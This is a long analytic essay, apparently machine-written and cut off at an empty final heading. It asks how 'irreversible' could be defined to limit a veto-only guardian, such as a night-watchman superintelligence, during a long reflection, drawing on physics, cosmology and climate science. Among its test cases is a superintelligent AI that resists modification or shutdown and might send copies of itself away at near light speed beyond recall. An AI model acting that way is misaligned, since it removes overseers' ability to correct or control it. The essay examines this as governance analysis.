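# Defining irreversibility to limit a guardian's veto during a long reflection

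## The proposal: a guardian that may block only irreversible actions

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, once safe from extinction and comparable disasters, avoids irreversible actions while it works out what future it should aim for. The idea comes from two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill, who described it in interviews in 2018 and in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and Toby Ord, who made it part of a larger plan for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020). Such a period would probably need a guardian, a human or artificial authority that protects it from people unwilling to wait. A guardian powerful enough to do this would also be powerful enough to rule. One way to contain it is to make it veto-only, meaning that it may block irreversible actions but may not order or carry out policies of its own. How well this contains the guardian depends on what "irreversible"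 means.

### What the long reflection is

Ord's plan has three phases: humanity reaches existential security, then reflects, then achieves its potential. Existential security is a state in which the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential is low and stays low, though not necessarily zero. *What is existential security*, a forum digest of this part of the book, repeats Ord's example. At a steady risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk began at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be better than 90 per cent.

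The second phase is meant to reach a final answer to the question of which future is best, according to passages from Ord's seventh chapter quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post. That may be the true answer, if moral questions have one, or else the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If they never converge, the aim is the best available conciliation between the remaining views. In a note, Ord considers deals that would divide the galaxies among rival worldviews.

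Estimates of how long the reflection would take differ by several orders of magnitude. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Long reflection* lists figures from "centuries (or more)" in Ord to perhaps a million years in one of MacAskill's interviews. The case for taking so long rests on past moral error. In one of the early statements collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill points to Aristotle, who defended slavery despite being brilliant and morally committed. People today are probably making mistakes of the same size, so they should keep their options open while they learn more. MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years and compares this, in a future of billions of years, to the few minutes a person might spend thinking about values before choosing a career.

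Ord expects progress in most areas to continue during the long reflection, and offers the Renaissance as a rough model, an intellectual project that ran for centuries alongside everything else. People could also take large steps before they finish reflecting. Ord asks only that they be confident enough in the broad shape of the goal before each bold step that "could plausibly lock in substantial aspects of our future trajectory". Lock-in means that some feature of civilization becomes stable for a very long time. MacAskill's examples of irreversible actions are locking in values and spreading across the stars. These phrases show what kind of act worries the two philosophers, but a guardian could not work out from them where its power stops, because "plausibly" and "substantial" both call for judgment and MacAskill's examples are easy cases.

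### Why a pause would need enforcing

A pause that relies on everyone's restraint fails when one party breaks it. Ord made this point about technology in general in a Future of Life Institute interview, *The Precipice* (2020). If one country holds off, others may run ahead and create similar risk. As a remedy, Ord favoured greater collective wisdom, including institutions that can overcome such tragedies of the commons between states. He did not conclude that people should now try to slow technology down.

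In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes the problem more generally. Competition between actors can push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, as Assadi thinks it did with the rise of agriculture. A world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers could in principle stop this, but Assadi finds it hard to see what would stop it without any of them.

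MacAskill reaches a similar view in *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that a wholly laissez-faire approach cannot keep the future open, because cultural evolution would favour whichever ideologies produce the most military power and try to eliminate their competitors. People therefore have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox.

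The paradox makes critics uneasy. When a reader asked how anyone could stop unilateral acts without a totalitarian world government, MichaelA replied that nobody had a detailed answer, but that humanity would probably have solved much of the same problem in reaching existential security. Enforcement could also expand far beyond its starting point. MacAskill suggests that international norms or laws might have to keep any single country from becoming too populous, so that no one culture can conquer the rest. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a deliberately hostile reading of the plan, takes this suggestion to a worst case in which the United States might have to halt immigration at once and perhaps deport people.

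In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a central power able to promote a long reflection and limit competition between nations might itself freeze values. The EA Forum entry records a related objection. Getting existential risk close to zero will almost certainly require large irreversible decisions that the reflection was supposed to discuss, including decisions about global governance and space, and founding a guardian would be one of them.

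### The appeal of a veto, and what can go wrong with the word

A veto-only guardian partly addresses Hanson's worry. It could not raise taxes, redraw borders, pick a religion or order anyone to settle Mars. Parliaments could still pass laws, even bad ones, and the guardian could block only those with effects that later parliaments could not undo. It would also not need a theory of the good life. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, because that would close options before people had understood them. A guardian with no programme of its own would leave people to work out what is right.

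Wrongly blocking a project also seems less harmful than wrongly permitting an irreversible act, because people can usually resume the project later but cannot undo the act. The asymmetry is imperfect, since delay also does harm, some of which may be permanent. Ord's notes in *The Precipice* point towards a mild version of this veto. Some options are bad to have because using them would destroy many others, and deliberate extinction is the clearest example. Ord would delay humanity's ability to choose such options, or require a large supermajority, rather than remove them forever. A veto that such a majority could lift would fit this approach well.

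The proposal assumes that only some acts are irreversible, but strictly speaking, every act is. Nobody can unsay a sentence, and a farmer who ploughs a field this year can never make it a field that was left unploughed this year. A guardian that may block whatever changes the world permanently may therefore block anything, which lets it command others by refusing every course except the one it prefers.

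A less pedantic reading, which counts an act as irreversible if it would be too hard to undo, does not clearly avoid this problem. Hanson argues in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) that many small local choices move together, and that within a few decades they add up to changes people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. If they are as common as Hanson claims, a guardian that considers how hard cumulative effects are to reverse could claim authority over family size, migration or the spread of a language.

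The opposite mistake is to define "irreversible" so narrowly that it covers only what the laws of physics prevent anyone from undoing. A guardian using this definition would interfere with nearly no one, but it would also allow a world dictatorship enforced by machines, because someone could in principle switch the machines off. The long reflection is meant partly to prevent one faction from taking permanent control of the planet in this way.

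Ideally, the guardian's veto would rest on a bright line, a test that sorts every action into "blockable" or "not blockable" without case-by-case judgment. The alternative is a property that actions can have more or less of, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. In traffic law, for example, recklessness is a matter of degree, and courts argue over it case by case. Speed is a matter of degree too, but once a legislature has set a limit of 50 kilometres per hour, police can sort drivers with a radar gun. So a chosen cut-off can work like a bright line wherever people can measure the underlying quantity and agree on the number. With a guardian, much of the danger lies in who does the measuring and who chooses the cut-off.

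### The night watchman

The most concrete recent version of such a guardian is in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an online essay by an AI alignment researcher. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI system well beyond human ability. The researcher wrote the essay after a week's visit to the research organisation Forethought, and after April 2025, since it mentions *AI 2027*, a forecast from that month. Only after writing it did the researcher learn that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea in 2022 under essentially the same name.

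The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea in political theory that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, keeps a monopoly on force, and does nothing more. The essay applies this idea to geopolitics. It supposes that the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence, that the last stretch takes only a year or two, and that researchers have more or less learned how to make AI systems trustworthy. A leading power or a coalition, perhaps under a treaty between the two rivals, then builds a superintelligence whose one narrow task is to keep the peace. The major powers agree on a written statement of its duties, then verify that the builders trained the AI on that statement and built nothing hidden into it.

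The guardian's main duty is to stop large-scale aggression and catastrophe, such as the invasion of one state by another or the release of an engineered virus. National police would still handle individual murders. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the guardian would announce that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the guardian would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also prevent the training of rival superintelligences or audit them, and it would improve itself so that everyone else could be allowed more capable AI. It would also block premature claims to space. The essay compares these to an imagined treaty of 1700 in which England gives up its parts of Canada in return for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth, at a time when nobody could speak for later generations or understood what they were trading. If Singapore, say, bought a large share of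 the reachable universe today and sent probes to collect it, the guardian should stop the probes. It should also prevent other kinds of lock-in, such as AI-enforced authoritarianism, and stop extortion in negotiations between states.

Most of these duties are to block actions, so the watchman is close to a veto-only guardian, though it would also run surveillance and might earn its own resources in the world economy. Some of the actions it would block are reversible, since an invading army can withdraw and a state can repudiate a treaty it signed under threat. The duties form a list of things that the major powers might all agree to forbid. The researcher accepts that the list may omit some actions for political reasons, including through an explicit exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

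The list leaves edge cases to a later process. A group of humans, AI systems, or humans with AI help could rule on them, much as courts interpret statutes. Or the guardian could follow instructions to settle them itself, either by simulating what a named panel would agree on or by working out a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their strength. Changing the guardian's duties or retiring it should require a consensus of the major powers. The rules should not name today's powers, since they may no longer matter in a hundred years.

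Commenters on the essay soon found cases that process would have to settle. One asked what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, and argued that no simple and unambiguous rules can describe international politics without loopholes. Another doubted that anything in charge of the world could have a light touch in practice. Postponing hard cases is sensible in a treaty that has to win signatures quickly, but it lets the interpreters decide how far the guardian's power reaches in any case the list doesn't cover. Under the proportional bargain, that means the strongest states decide. A definition of "irreversible" that settled most cases in advance would leave the interpreters much less to decide.

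### What a usable definition has to do

To hold a guardian to its limit, a definition has to meet five requirements.

1. People can apply it before the act. A veto is useless once the probes have left, so the verdict must rest on what someone can observe or forecast at the time.
2. It catches the grave cases, such as the seizure of distant galaxies or the permanent fixing of one group's values.
3. It spares ordinary life. People should be able to build, trade, move house and pass laws without asking the guardian.
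4. It does not change with the wording of the act. A government that wants to launch a probe will call it an engine test, and its rivals will call the same launch the conquest of a galaxy. Cutting one large act into a hundred small ones should not alter the verdict either.
5. It does not depend on the values still under reflection. If "irreversible" means "destroys something precious for good", the guardian has to know what is precious, and finding that out is the purpose of the whole period.

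The fifth requirement is in tension with the second and third. Every act changes something permanently, so the obvious way to separate grave losses from trivial ones is to say which losses matter. MacAskill faces a similar difficulty in designing the reflection, and proposes committing only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge of the world and a greater ability to empathise. A definition of irreversibility could likewise count only what nearly every moral view regards as a loss, but it would cover fewer losses as moral disagreement widened.

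### Six test actions

The same six actions, put to each candidate definition in turn, show where the candidates differ.

- Launching self-replicating probes to other galaxies. The probes build copies of themselves from local material, so a single small launch could end in control of a galaxy.
- Letting a wild species die out. Nobody sets out to kill it. People go on farming and building, and one year the last animal dies.
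- Adopting a world charter with an unamendable clause. Ord recommends constitutions as a model because most of them allow later change while setting a very high bar for it. For one clause, this charter allows no change at all.
- Creating a superintelligent AI that resists modification. The night watchman comes close to being one, since it would prevent attempts to shut it down or alter its aims except through procedures agreed in advance.
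- Building a highway. This is the everyday case, though a highway moves towns and trade around in ways that nobody will ever fully undo.
- Refusing for a century to settle space. Here the act is an omission, and no one launches, signs or builds anything.

Most people who favour a long reflection would want the guardian to stop the probes and the charter, and to leave the highway alone. They would probably want it to stop the AI too, which would be a problem if the guardian is itself an AI of that kind. The species is a harder case because people disagree about how much its loss matters, and that question is itself under reflection. The refusal is roughly what everybody would have to do during a long reflection. Ord thinks humanity has time for this, because other galaxies would take millions of years to reach, so a decision about settling them could wait even longer than a few centuries.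 But if a definition classed the refusal as irreversible, the guardian would have grounds to veto the pause it was set up to protect.

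## Physical irreversibility: what the laws of nature forbid undoing

Physics seems a natural place to look for a clear limit on a guardian's veto. No vote or invention can change a law of nature, so a guardian that blocked only what those laws make permanent would not have to guess what people might later be able or willing to undo. Physicists also have an exact meaning for "irreversible", which comes from thermodynamics, the science of heat and energy, and is based on entropy.

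### Entropy

Rudolf Clausius, a German physicist, worked out the idea of entropy in the 1850s. A body at absolute temperature T gains entropy Q/T when it takes in a small amount of heat Q, and loses Q/T when it gives off that much heat. Suppose someone boils an egg and leaves the pan to cool. While the water is still near 373 kelvin (100°C), it gives 1,000 joules to a kitchen at 293 kelvin (20°C). The water's entropy falls by 1,000/373, or about 2.7 joules per kelvin, and the kitchen's rises by 1,000/293, or about 3.4, so the total rises by about 0.7. Heat flowing from hot to cold always raises the total, because the colder body has the smaller T. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system never falls, so the heat will not flow back into the pan on its own.

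Ludwig Boltzmann later explained why. In his formula, S = k ln W, S is the entropy, k is a very small constant, and W is the number of ways to arrange the atoms that would look the same to an observer. In a raw egg, each protein has a particular folded shape. Cooking unfolds the proteins and tangles them together, and there are vastly more tangled arrangements than folded ones. The laws that govern single atoms work equally well forwards and backwards, so a spontaneous return is possible in principle but extremely improbable. The extra 0.7 joules per kelvin in the example multiplies W by e to the power of about 5 × 10²².

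People can lower entropy in one place if they raise it by more somewhere else, as a refrigerator does. In 2015 a team of chemists untangled a protein from boiled egg white, using urea and a fast-spinning tube. But the motor gave off heat, and nobody can restore both the egg and everything around it. Uffink notes in *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law* that Max Planck took the second law to express the irreversibility of all natural processes. A textbook reversible process would have to stay in balance at every step and yet keep moving, which Norton (2016), in *The impossible process*, treats as something no real process can do.

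A highway is irreversible in the same way as the egg. A crew can dig it up and sow grass, but they cannot unburn the diesel used to build it, and removing it burns more. A veto based on this definition would therefore cover every act, including undoing an earlier one, and even the guardian's own deliberations, since brains and computers give off heat.

Blocking only acts that produce a lot of entropy would not rescue the definition. A legislature could set such a limit, since the amount is measurable, but it would in effect limit energy use. Boiling a litre of water takes more than 300,000 joules and signing a world charter takes a few, so boiling the water would come closer to the limit, even if the charter bound humanity permanently.

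### Time runs one way

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reaches the same result without physics, arguing in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that every loss is in a sense irreversible because time is linear. This would be true even in a world without friction or heat, and it applies to omissions as well as acts. If a government delays an Alaskan oil project for five years, the chance to use that oil during those years is permanently lost.

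Sunstein argues that whether an act is irreversible depends on how people describe it. Suppose a government builds a highway in upstate New York in May. The decision is final if it is described as "using the land in May", because nothing else will happen on that land that May, but it is reversible if described as "having a highway there", because a later government can remove the road. A guardian's jurisdiction would then depend on who drafted the description, and a usable definition has to avoid that dependence on wording.

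Environmentalists mean something narrower, which Sunstein suggests is a large and lasting change for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth or a tiny forest without wildlife is irreversible, but neither loss justifies a special principle. On this reading, a bad effect is worse if it lasts. This is sensible advice for a court or an environmental agency, which can take its idea of harm from existing law. But a guardian of the long reflection would have to decide what counts as worse before the reflection had settled it.

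In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The thermodynamic sense is the most clearly descriptive, since a physicist can calculate the change in entropy when an egg is boiled without judging whether the change was good. The medical sense is harder to separate from evaluation. Doctors speak of irreversible damage to a kidney, and "damage" implies that the patient would be better off if the kidney returned to a healthy state.

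In economics, an irreversible investment is one whose cost the investor cannot get back. Sunstein's examples include advertising and, in part, office computers, which sell second-hand for much less than they cost. An accountant can measure that loss without judging whether the computers were a good idea. But the resale price depends on what other people want, so the economic sense reflects people's values without endorsing them. Of the three senses, only the thermodynamic one is independent of what anyone wants, and it counts every action as irreversible.

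### Extinction and lost information

In a stricter physical sense, which does not cover everything, an act could count as irreversible only if no later effort, using any technology the laws of physics allow, could restore what it destroyed. This sense ignores the diesel and the waste heat and considers only the thing itself. A field under a highway could easily be restored. The standard example of something that could not be is an extinct species.

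Sunstein writes that a lost species is "probably" lost forever, and biologists' later attempts to reverse extinction give some reason for the "probably". The last bucardo, a wild goat of the Pyrenees, died in January 2000. Biologists had frozen some of its skin cells the year before, and in 2003 they used them to clone a kid, which died of a lung defect within minutes. All the cells came from one female, so even a healthy clone would have had no mate. In 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences presented wolf pups as dire wolves, an Ice Age species, after making 20 edits to the grey wolf genome. Many biologists regarded the pups as modified grey wolves.

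The obstacles in these cases are practical, and none is a law of physics. If people hold frozen cells from many animals of both sexes, and a related species can carry the young, extinction looks more like a long interruption. A genome on a hard drive is a poorer record because it lacks the egg cell, the womb, the gut microbes, and whatever the young learn from their parents, such as a song or a migration route. But people could record much of that too. Whether an extinction is strictly irreversible therefore depends on what people stored beforehand and how close a copy must be to count as the same species.

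A guardian could adopt a rule permitting the extinction once biologists had frozen the samples needed to restore the species. Anyone who cares about the animals living in the wild would find this rule perverse, but it would follow from the definition, which concerns whether people could restore the species, not whether they would.

Information that exists in only one place is a better candidate for permanent loss. Suppose someone burns the only manuscript of a poem. Because the laws governing atoms work both forwards and backwards in time, the text survives in principle in the exact motions of the ash, the smoke and the light from the fire. But some of that light escapes into space, where nothing can catch up with it, and without it nobody could run the fire backwards, however good their instruments. Given enough time, a computer could print every possible poem, including the lost one, but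 nobody could tell which it was.

A rule against destroying the last copy of anything would be fairly precise, and people could often apply it before acting. But it would also cover ordinary events. Every death destroys memories that nobody wrote down, and a road crew that cuts through a buried village destroys evidence that no archaeologist had recorded. To exempt such cases, the guardian would have to decide which information is worth keeping, and that decision depends on the values still under reflection.

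### The edge of the reachable universe

The strongest candidate for a physical bright line is the cosmological event horizon, the boundary of the region that something leaving Earth now could still reach. Nothing travels faster than light, and space is expanding, so places beyond that boundary are already too far away to reach.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates where it lies. Let a(t) be the scale factor, the size of the universe at time t compared with its size today. Light covers a distance c dt in a short time dt, but because space goes on stretching, that stretch of the journey counts for only c dt/a(t) on a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance. Adding up all future stretches gives the greatest distance on the map that light leaving today can ever cover:

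R = c ∫ dt/a(t), from now to the infinite future.

If a(t) grows fast enough, the integral is finite even though the journey never ends. According to *On horizons and the cosmic landscape*, a universe that expands forever has an event horizon exactly when this integral converges. In the standard model of cosmology, cosmic distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they already doubled at that constant rate, the integral would be 12 billion light-years divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or 17.3 billion light-years. The expansion has not yet reached that constant rate, and Ord's figure for today is 16.5 billion light-years.

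That radius contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 per cent of those astronomers can observe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deed Field, a photograph of very remote galaxies, now lie beyond this limit, so nobody on Earth will ever see them as they are today. Each year the radius of the reachable region shrinks on the map by about one light-year, and about three more galaxies move out of reach. Ord puts the yearly loss at one part in 5 billion by volume, which would come to about 0.02 per cent after a million years and 20 per cent after a billion.

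These figures are for travel at the speed of light. A craft that maintains a fixed fraction of that speed can reach the same fraction of the distance, so at a tenth of light speed it can reach only a thousandth of the volume. The limit does not apply within the Local Group, because gravity holds the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies there together, and the expansion of the universe will never separate them. Everything outside the group will be out of reach in about 150 billion years.

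The horizon is as sharp a boundary as any in physics, but it divides places, and a guardian has to classify acts. We could define an act as irreversible if it sends something where nobody can ever follow. Taken literally, this covers shining a torch at the night sky. Ord notes that some of the photons will eventually reach the edge of the affectable universe, and nothing can catch them on the way. The definition therefore also has to require that the thing sent can do something when it arrives, as a self-replicating probe can.

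A probe may also settle too far away for anyone at home to learn what it has done. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2022) considers probes that fly out at a fraction v of light speed and then exchange messages with home. The flight and each message use up part of a fixed distance R, so only a fraction 1/(1 + vn)³ of the territory that the probes finally settle is close enough for n successive messages. With probes at 0.9 of light speed, about 15 per cent of the colonies could report home, and fewer than 5 per cent could also receive a reply. In the rest, a settlement treaty would depend on whatever enforcement travelled with the probes, because no court on Earth could both hear of a breach and respond to it.

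### Chasing a probe

Losing contact with a colony is different from being unable to stop the probe that founds it. Suppose a faction launches a probe at 0.9 times the speed of light (0.9c), and the guardian sends a pursuer at 0.99c ten years later. The probe has a lead of 9 light-years, but the pursuer gains 0.09 light-years every year and catches it after 100 years. The expansion of space is negligible over these distances. In general, a pursuer with speed u that leaves h years after a probe with speed v needs vh/(u − v) years to catch it.

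A pursuer travelling at 0.999c gains 0.009 light-years a year on a probe travelling at 0.99c, so it takes 1,100 years to close a lead of 9.9 light-years. If the pursuer only matches the probe's speed, it never catches up.

A chase of 1,100 years is very short compared with the journey to another galaxy. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, and the pursuer at 0.99c would arrive there roughly 250,000 years before the probe at 0.9c, with plenty of time to prepare. Even for the most distant targets, and allowing for the expansion of the universe, that pursuer could leave more than a billion years late and still catch the probe somewhere, if both craft keep their speeds relative to the galaxies they pass.

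A radio message travels faster than any craft. One sent ten years after the launch would overtake the 0.9c probe in 90 years and the 0.99c probe in 990. If the builders gave the probe a receiver and programmed it to turn back on command, the launch would be reversible for a very long time. Builders who wanted to escape would do neither. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) consider this situation in *Outrunning the law* and think that fleeing pursuers at a significant fraction of the speed of light is one of the most likely choices for competing groups in deep space.

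A launch is therefore sharply irreversible only under certain assumptions about technology. The probe must leave at close to the highest speed anyone will ever achieve and ignore recall signals. Any pursuer that catches it must be unable to disable it or, if it has scattered copies over a thousand star systems, to find them all. The speed of light limits how fast future pursuers can travel, so a probe at 0.999c is a safer case for a veto than one at 0.1c. But a guardian ruling on a launch at 0.5c would have to forecast the engines and weapons of later centuries.

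The rule would also give the guardian an incentive to let its pursuit fleet decay. It could veto a launch only if its pursuers couldn't catch the probe, so the slower they became, the more launches it could veto. To prevent this, the definition would have to refer to the best pursuers anyone could build, and the guardian's engineers would presumably decide what those were.

### If the expansion changes

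Ord's event horizon depends on the standard model, in which dark energy, the unexplained property of empty space that speeds up the expansion of the universe, always has the same strength. That assumption is now disputed. DESI, a survey that is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, reported in March 2025 that the acceleration seems to be dwindling. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes the Edinburgh astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" by the result. The DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou thinks it even less likely that their interpretation is right.

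Other evidence does not settle the matter. *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the final results of another large galaxy survey also don't quite fit the standard model. *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) describes astronomers' relief at the conclusion that the expansion is still accelerating. This is compatible with DESI's result, because the acceleration can weaken without stopping.

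The horizon depends on how far dark energy fades. Cosmologists describe dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, w, which is −1 in the standard model. Ord finds that any constant w between −1 and −1/3 would give roughly the same result, with a finite number of galaxies within reach. Above −1/3, the limit would disappear and a traveller with enough time could in principle reach any galaxy. The expansion might even reverse. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, fitted one model of changing dark energy to the data and found a 93.8 per cent preference for a future that may end in collapse. That percentage holds within their model, and other models give other futures.

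Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, allow for a more exotic possibility, that strong gravitational effects might let life or information cross what look like causal boundaries. These doubts should trouble a guardian less than the uncertainty about engines, because the horizon takes billions of years to make much difference, whereas a chase between two craft may be over in a few centuries.

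### The six test actions

All six test actions are irreversible in the thermodynamic sense. Launching the probes, building the highway and signing the charter all raise entropy, and so does everything people do during a century in which they refuse to settle space. The actions do differ in the stricter sense, in which an act is irreversible only if no later effort could restore what it destroyed.

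| Test action | Could any later effort restore what it destroyed? |
|---|---|
| Launching self-replicating probes | Yes, if a faster craft or a recall signal can stop them. No, if they leave at a speed nobody can beat and ignore all signals. |
| Letting a species die out | Largely, if people have stored enough living cells and records. No, for whatever nobody recorded. |
| Adopting an unamendable charter | Yes. No law of nature prevents people from ignoring or replacing it. |
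| Creating an AI that resists modification | Yes, as long as its hardware is within reach. No, if it sends copies of itself away at close to light speed. |
| Building a highway | Yes for the land. No for unrecorded remains that the crew destroys. |
| Refusing for a century to settle space | No. About 300 galaxies pass out of reach for good. |

Only the refusal gets an unqualified "no". The loss of three galaxies a year is certain under the standard model, and no later technology can reverse it, so a guardian that took the stricter sense literally could veto the long reflection itself. The loss is also tiny, about one part in 50 million of what is within reach today. An exemption for small losses would solve the problem, but someone would have to set the threshold, and irreversibility would become a matter of degree.

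Only the charter gets an unqualified "yes", because courts, armies and habits would make it permanent. While the AI stays on Earth, its permanence would also come from keeping people away from the switch rather than from any law of physics.

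## Recovery time and cost: irreversible for practical purposes

People who call a decision irreversible usually mean that undoing it would take too long or cost too much, not that it would be physically impossible. Sunstein writes that because some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, climate change threatens to be irreversible "at least for all practical purposes". The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston used the same everyday sense in a rule for companies. The reversibility maxim, one of many in Rolston's *Just environmental business* (1984), tells them not to disturb an ecosystem unless people could later "put it back as it was" if they wished.

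This maxim is close to the rule a guardian would enforce, but it lacks a deadline and a budget. People could restore nearly anything or almost nothing, depending on how much time and money they had. Someone would have to set the deadline and the budget before the maxim could limit a veto.

### Two ways to measure recovery time

The best-known definitions based on time come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. According to the glossary of its fifth assessment report, in the copy posted by the IPCC (2018), a change is irreversible if natural processes would take significantly longer to restore the system than the system took to change. Under the sixth report's definition, the recovery time must instead be much longer than "the time scale of interest", which is a chosen horizon.

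The two definitions can classify the same loss differently. Suppose a company clears a forest in one year and the forest needs 150 years to grow back. Recovery takes 150 times as long as the clearing, so the loss is irreversible under the fifth report's definition. Under the sixth report's definition, with a horizon of 1,000 years, it is reversible. If an ice sheet melts over 5,000 years and would take another 5,000 to regrow, the loss is reversible under the fifth report's definition and irreversible under the sixth's. The fifth report gives centuries to millennia as its timescale of interest, but does not use that figure when comparing recovery time with the time the loss took.

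The fifth report's definition might appeal to a guardian's designers because nobody has to choose a horizon, but it makes irreversibility depend on how fast the damage is done. If the company took 150 years to clear the forest and kept the land bare until it had finished, the clearing would take as long as the recovery and would no longer count as irreversible. Felling a single tree would still count, because it takes minutes and replacing the tree takes decades. A guardian could therefore stop someone from felling the tree but would have to permit the slow clearing of the whole forest. The sixth report's definition avoids this absurd result, but it requires somebody to choose a horizon.

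Both definitions consider only natural recovery. This suits climate scientists, who want to know what the climate would do if left alone. The World's *The climate word of the day is ‘irreversible’* (2014) quotes a passage of the fifth report, which concludes that most aspects of the climate change caused by carbon dioxide are irreversible because the extra gas remains in the air for so long. Removing the gas with machines would not change that conclusion. A guardian needs a measure that also counts what people can undo. An abandoned highway might take centuries to crumble and grow over, but a crew could remove it in a year or two. A world charter has no natural recovery, since only people can repeal it.

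### How environmental scientists use the word

Scientists who study environmental damage have not agreed on a definition of irreversibility that a guardian could use. For *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 in which one of the two terms mattered to the argument. Only about a quarter of the 91 defined the term. Just over half gave a timescale in decades, centuries or millennia. Nearly a fifth gave no clear timescale, and some of those used phrases such as "on human timescales".

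The review distinguishes relative from categorical irreversibility. A change is relatively irreversible if nothing will undo it within some period that matters to people, though something may later. It is categorically irreversible if it can never be undone, and extinction is the usual example. Only the categorical sense could be defined without a time horizon, and Buhr and colleagues note that even extinction may not qualify if attempts to revive lost species succeed.

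For the relative sense, the review reports two kinds of time horizon from influential studies of climate tipping points: a "political" horizon of under 100 years, roughly the period for which governments might plan, and an "ethical" horizon of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Buhr and colleagues think the choice between them should be open to democratic deliberation. They also warn that researchers and land managers may use "reversible" differently, with researchers thinking in centuries and managers in years or decades. Two honest officials using the same definition could therefore disagree about whether damage to a wetland is reversible.

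In their review, Buhr and colleagues also conclude that "irreversible" has become what philosophers call a "thick" concept in environmental research, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. In thermodynamics the word is neutral. A scientist may truthfully say that the melting of an ice sheet is reversible over geological time. But if species die out while the ice is gone, calling the melting reversible implies that those species are dispensable. The word is also used to warn. Of 319 further articles that used it or its opposite only in passing, 38 per cent contained a warning. A guardian that took its definition from this literature would adopt its value judgments too.

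American law uses the term vaguely. As Sunstein notes, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in a proposed action, and courts insist that they do so before making the commitment. The vagueness does limited harm because an agency may still go ahead after discussing the commitment. Under a veto, a dispute over what counts as irreversible would decide whether the project happened.

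### Hysteresis: when removing the cause is not enough

Some systems do not return to their old state when people remove whatever pushed them out of it. This property is called hysteresis, and a one-line model shows how it works:

dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, with x = −1 for a rainforest and x = +1 for a savannah, and dx/dt is the speed at which that state changes. The parameter a is the pressure people put on the forest, for example by warming the climate.

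With no pressure (a = 0), the system can rest at −1, 0 or +1, because dx/dt is zero at those values. The forest (−1) and the savannah (+1) are both stable. If a drought moves the forest from −1 to −0.9, dx/dt is −0.9 + 0.729 = −0.171, so the system moves back toward −1. The point at 0 is unstable, and any nudge sends the system toward −1 or +1.

If a rises slowly to 0.3, the forest state shifts only to about x = −0.79, and lowering a again would restore it fully. The forest state disappears when a exceeds 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, because the lowest value of x − x³ on the forest side is −2/(3√3), at x = −1/√3. Above this threshold, dx/dt is positive throughout the forest's range, so x rises until the system reaches the savannah state. At a = 0.4, x settles near 1.16.

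Suppose people then regret the change and bring a back to zero. The system settles at +1, still a savannah. They have to push a below −0.385 to return the system to the forest side, where it will remain after a returns to zero. Whether the change is reversible therefore depends on how far they can lower a, even though the equation stays the same. The change is reversible if they can reach −0.4, but if they can only stop the pressure and cannot push a below zero, it is irreversible however long they wait.

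The loss of Greenland's ice is a real example. According to Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023), the loss is technically reversible, but the ice would return much more slowly than it is now disappearing, and only if the world became cooler than it was before industrialisation. A civilization could therefore restore the ice only if it could cool the planet, not just stop emitting greenhouse gases, and was willing to wait.

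Scientists disagree on what to call the model's behaviour. The climate scientist Tim Lenton, whose definition Buhr and colleagues quote, calls a change irreversible if the system fails to recover when the pressure drops back below the tipping point, even if a larger reduction would restore it. The tipped forest meets this definition. Other researchers in the review call such a case hysteresis and reserve "irreversible" for systems that no reduction can restore.

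In the model, if people suddenly raise a from zero to 0.4, the system takes about 17 units of time to move from −1 to 0, because it slows almost to a halt near where the forest state used to be. Until it reaches 0, people can save the forest by returning a to zero, so the loss becomes hard to reverse only if they fail to respond in time. A veto-only guardian cannot order them to respond. To be sure of protecting the forest, it would have to block the original increase, even though that increase would still be reversible at that point.

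The guardian also might not know which increase in pressure to block. Rosier and colleagues, in a 2021 paper quoted in the same review, point out that without some prior knowledge of a system, people generally cannot tell whether it has passed a tipping point except by reversing the pressure and watching what happens, which is too late for a veto.

### What undoing costs, and who pays

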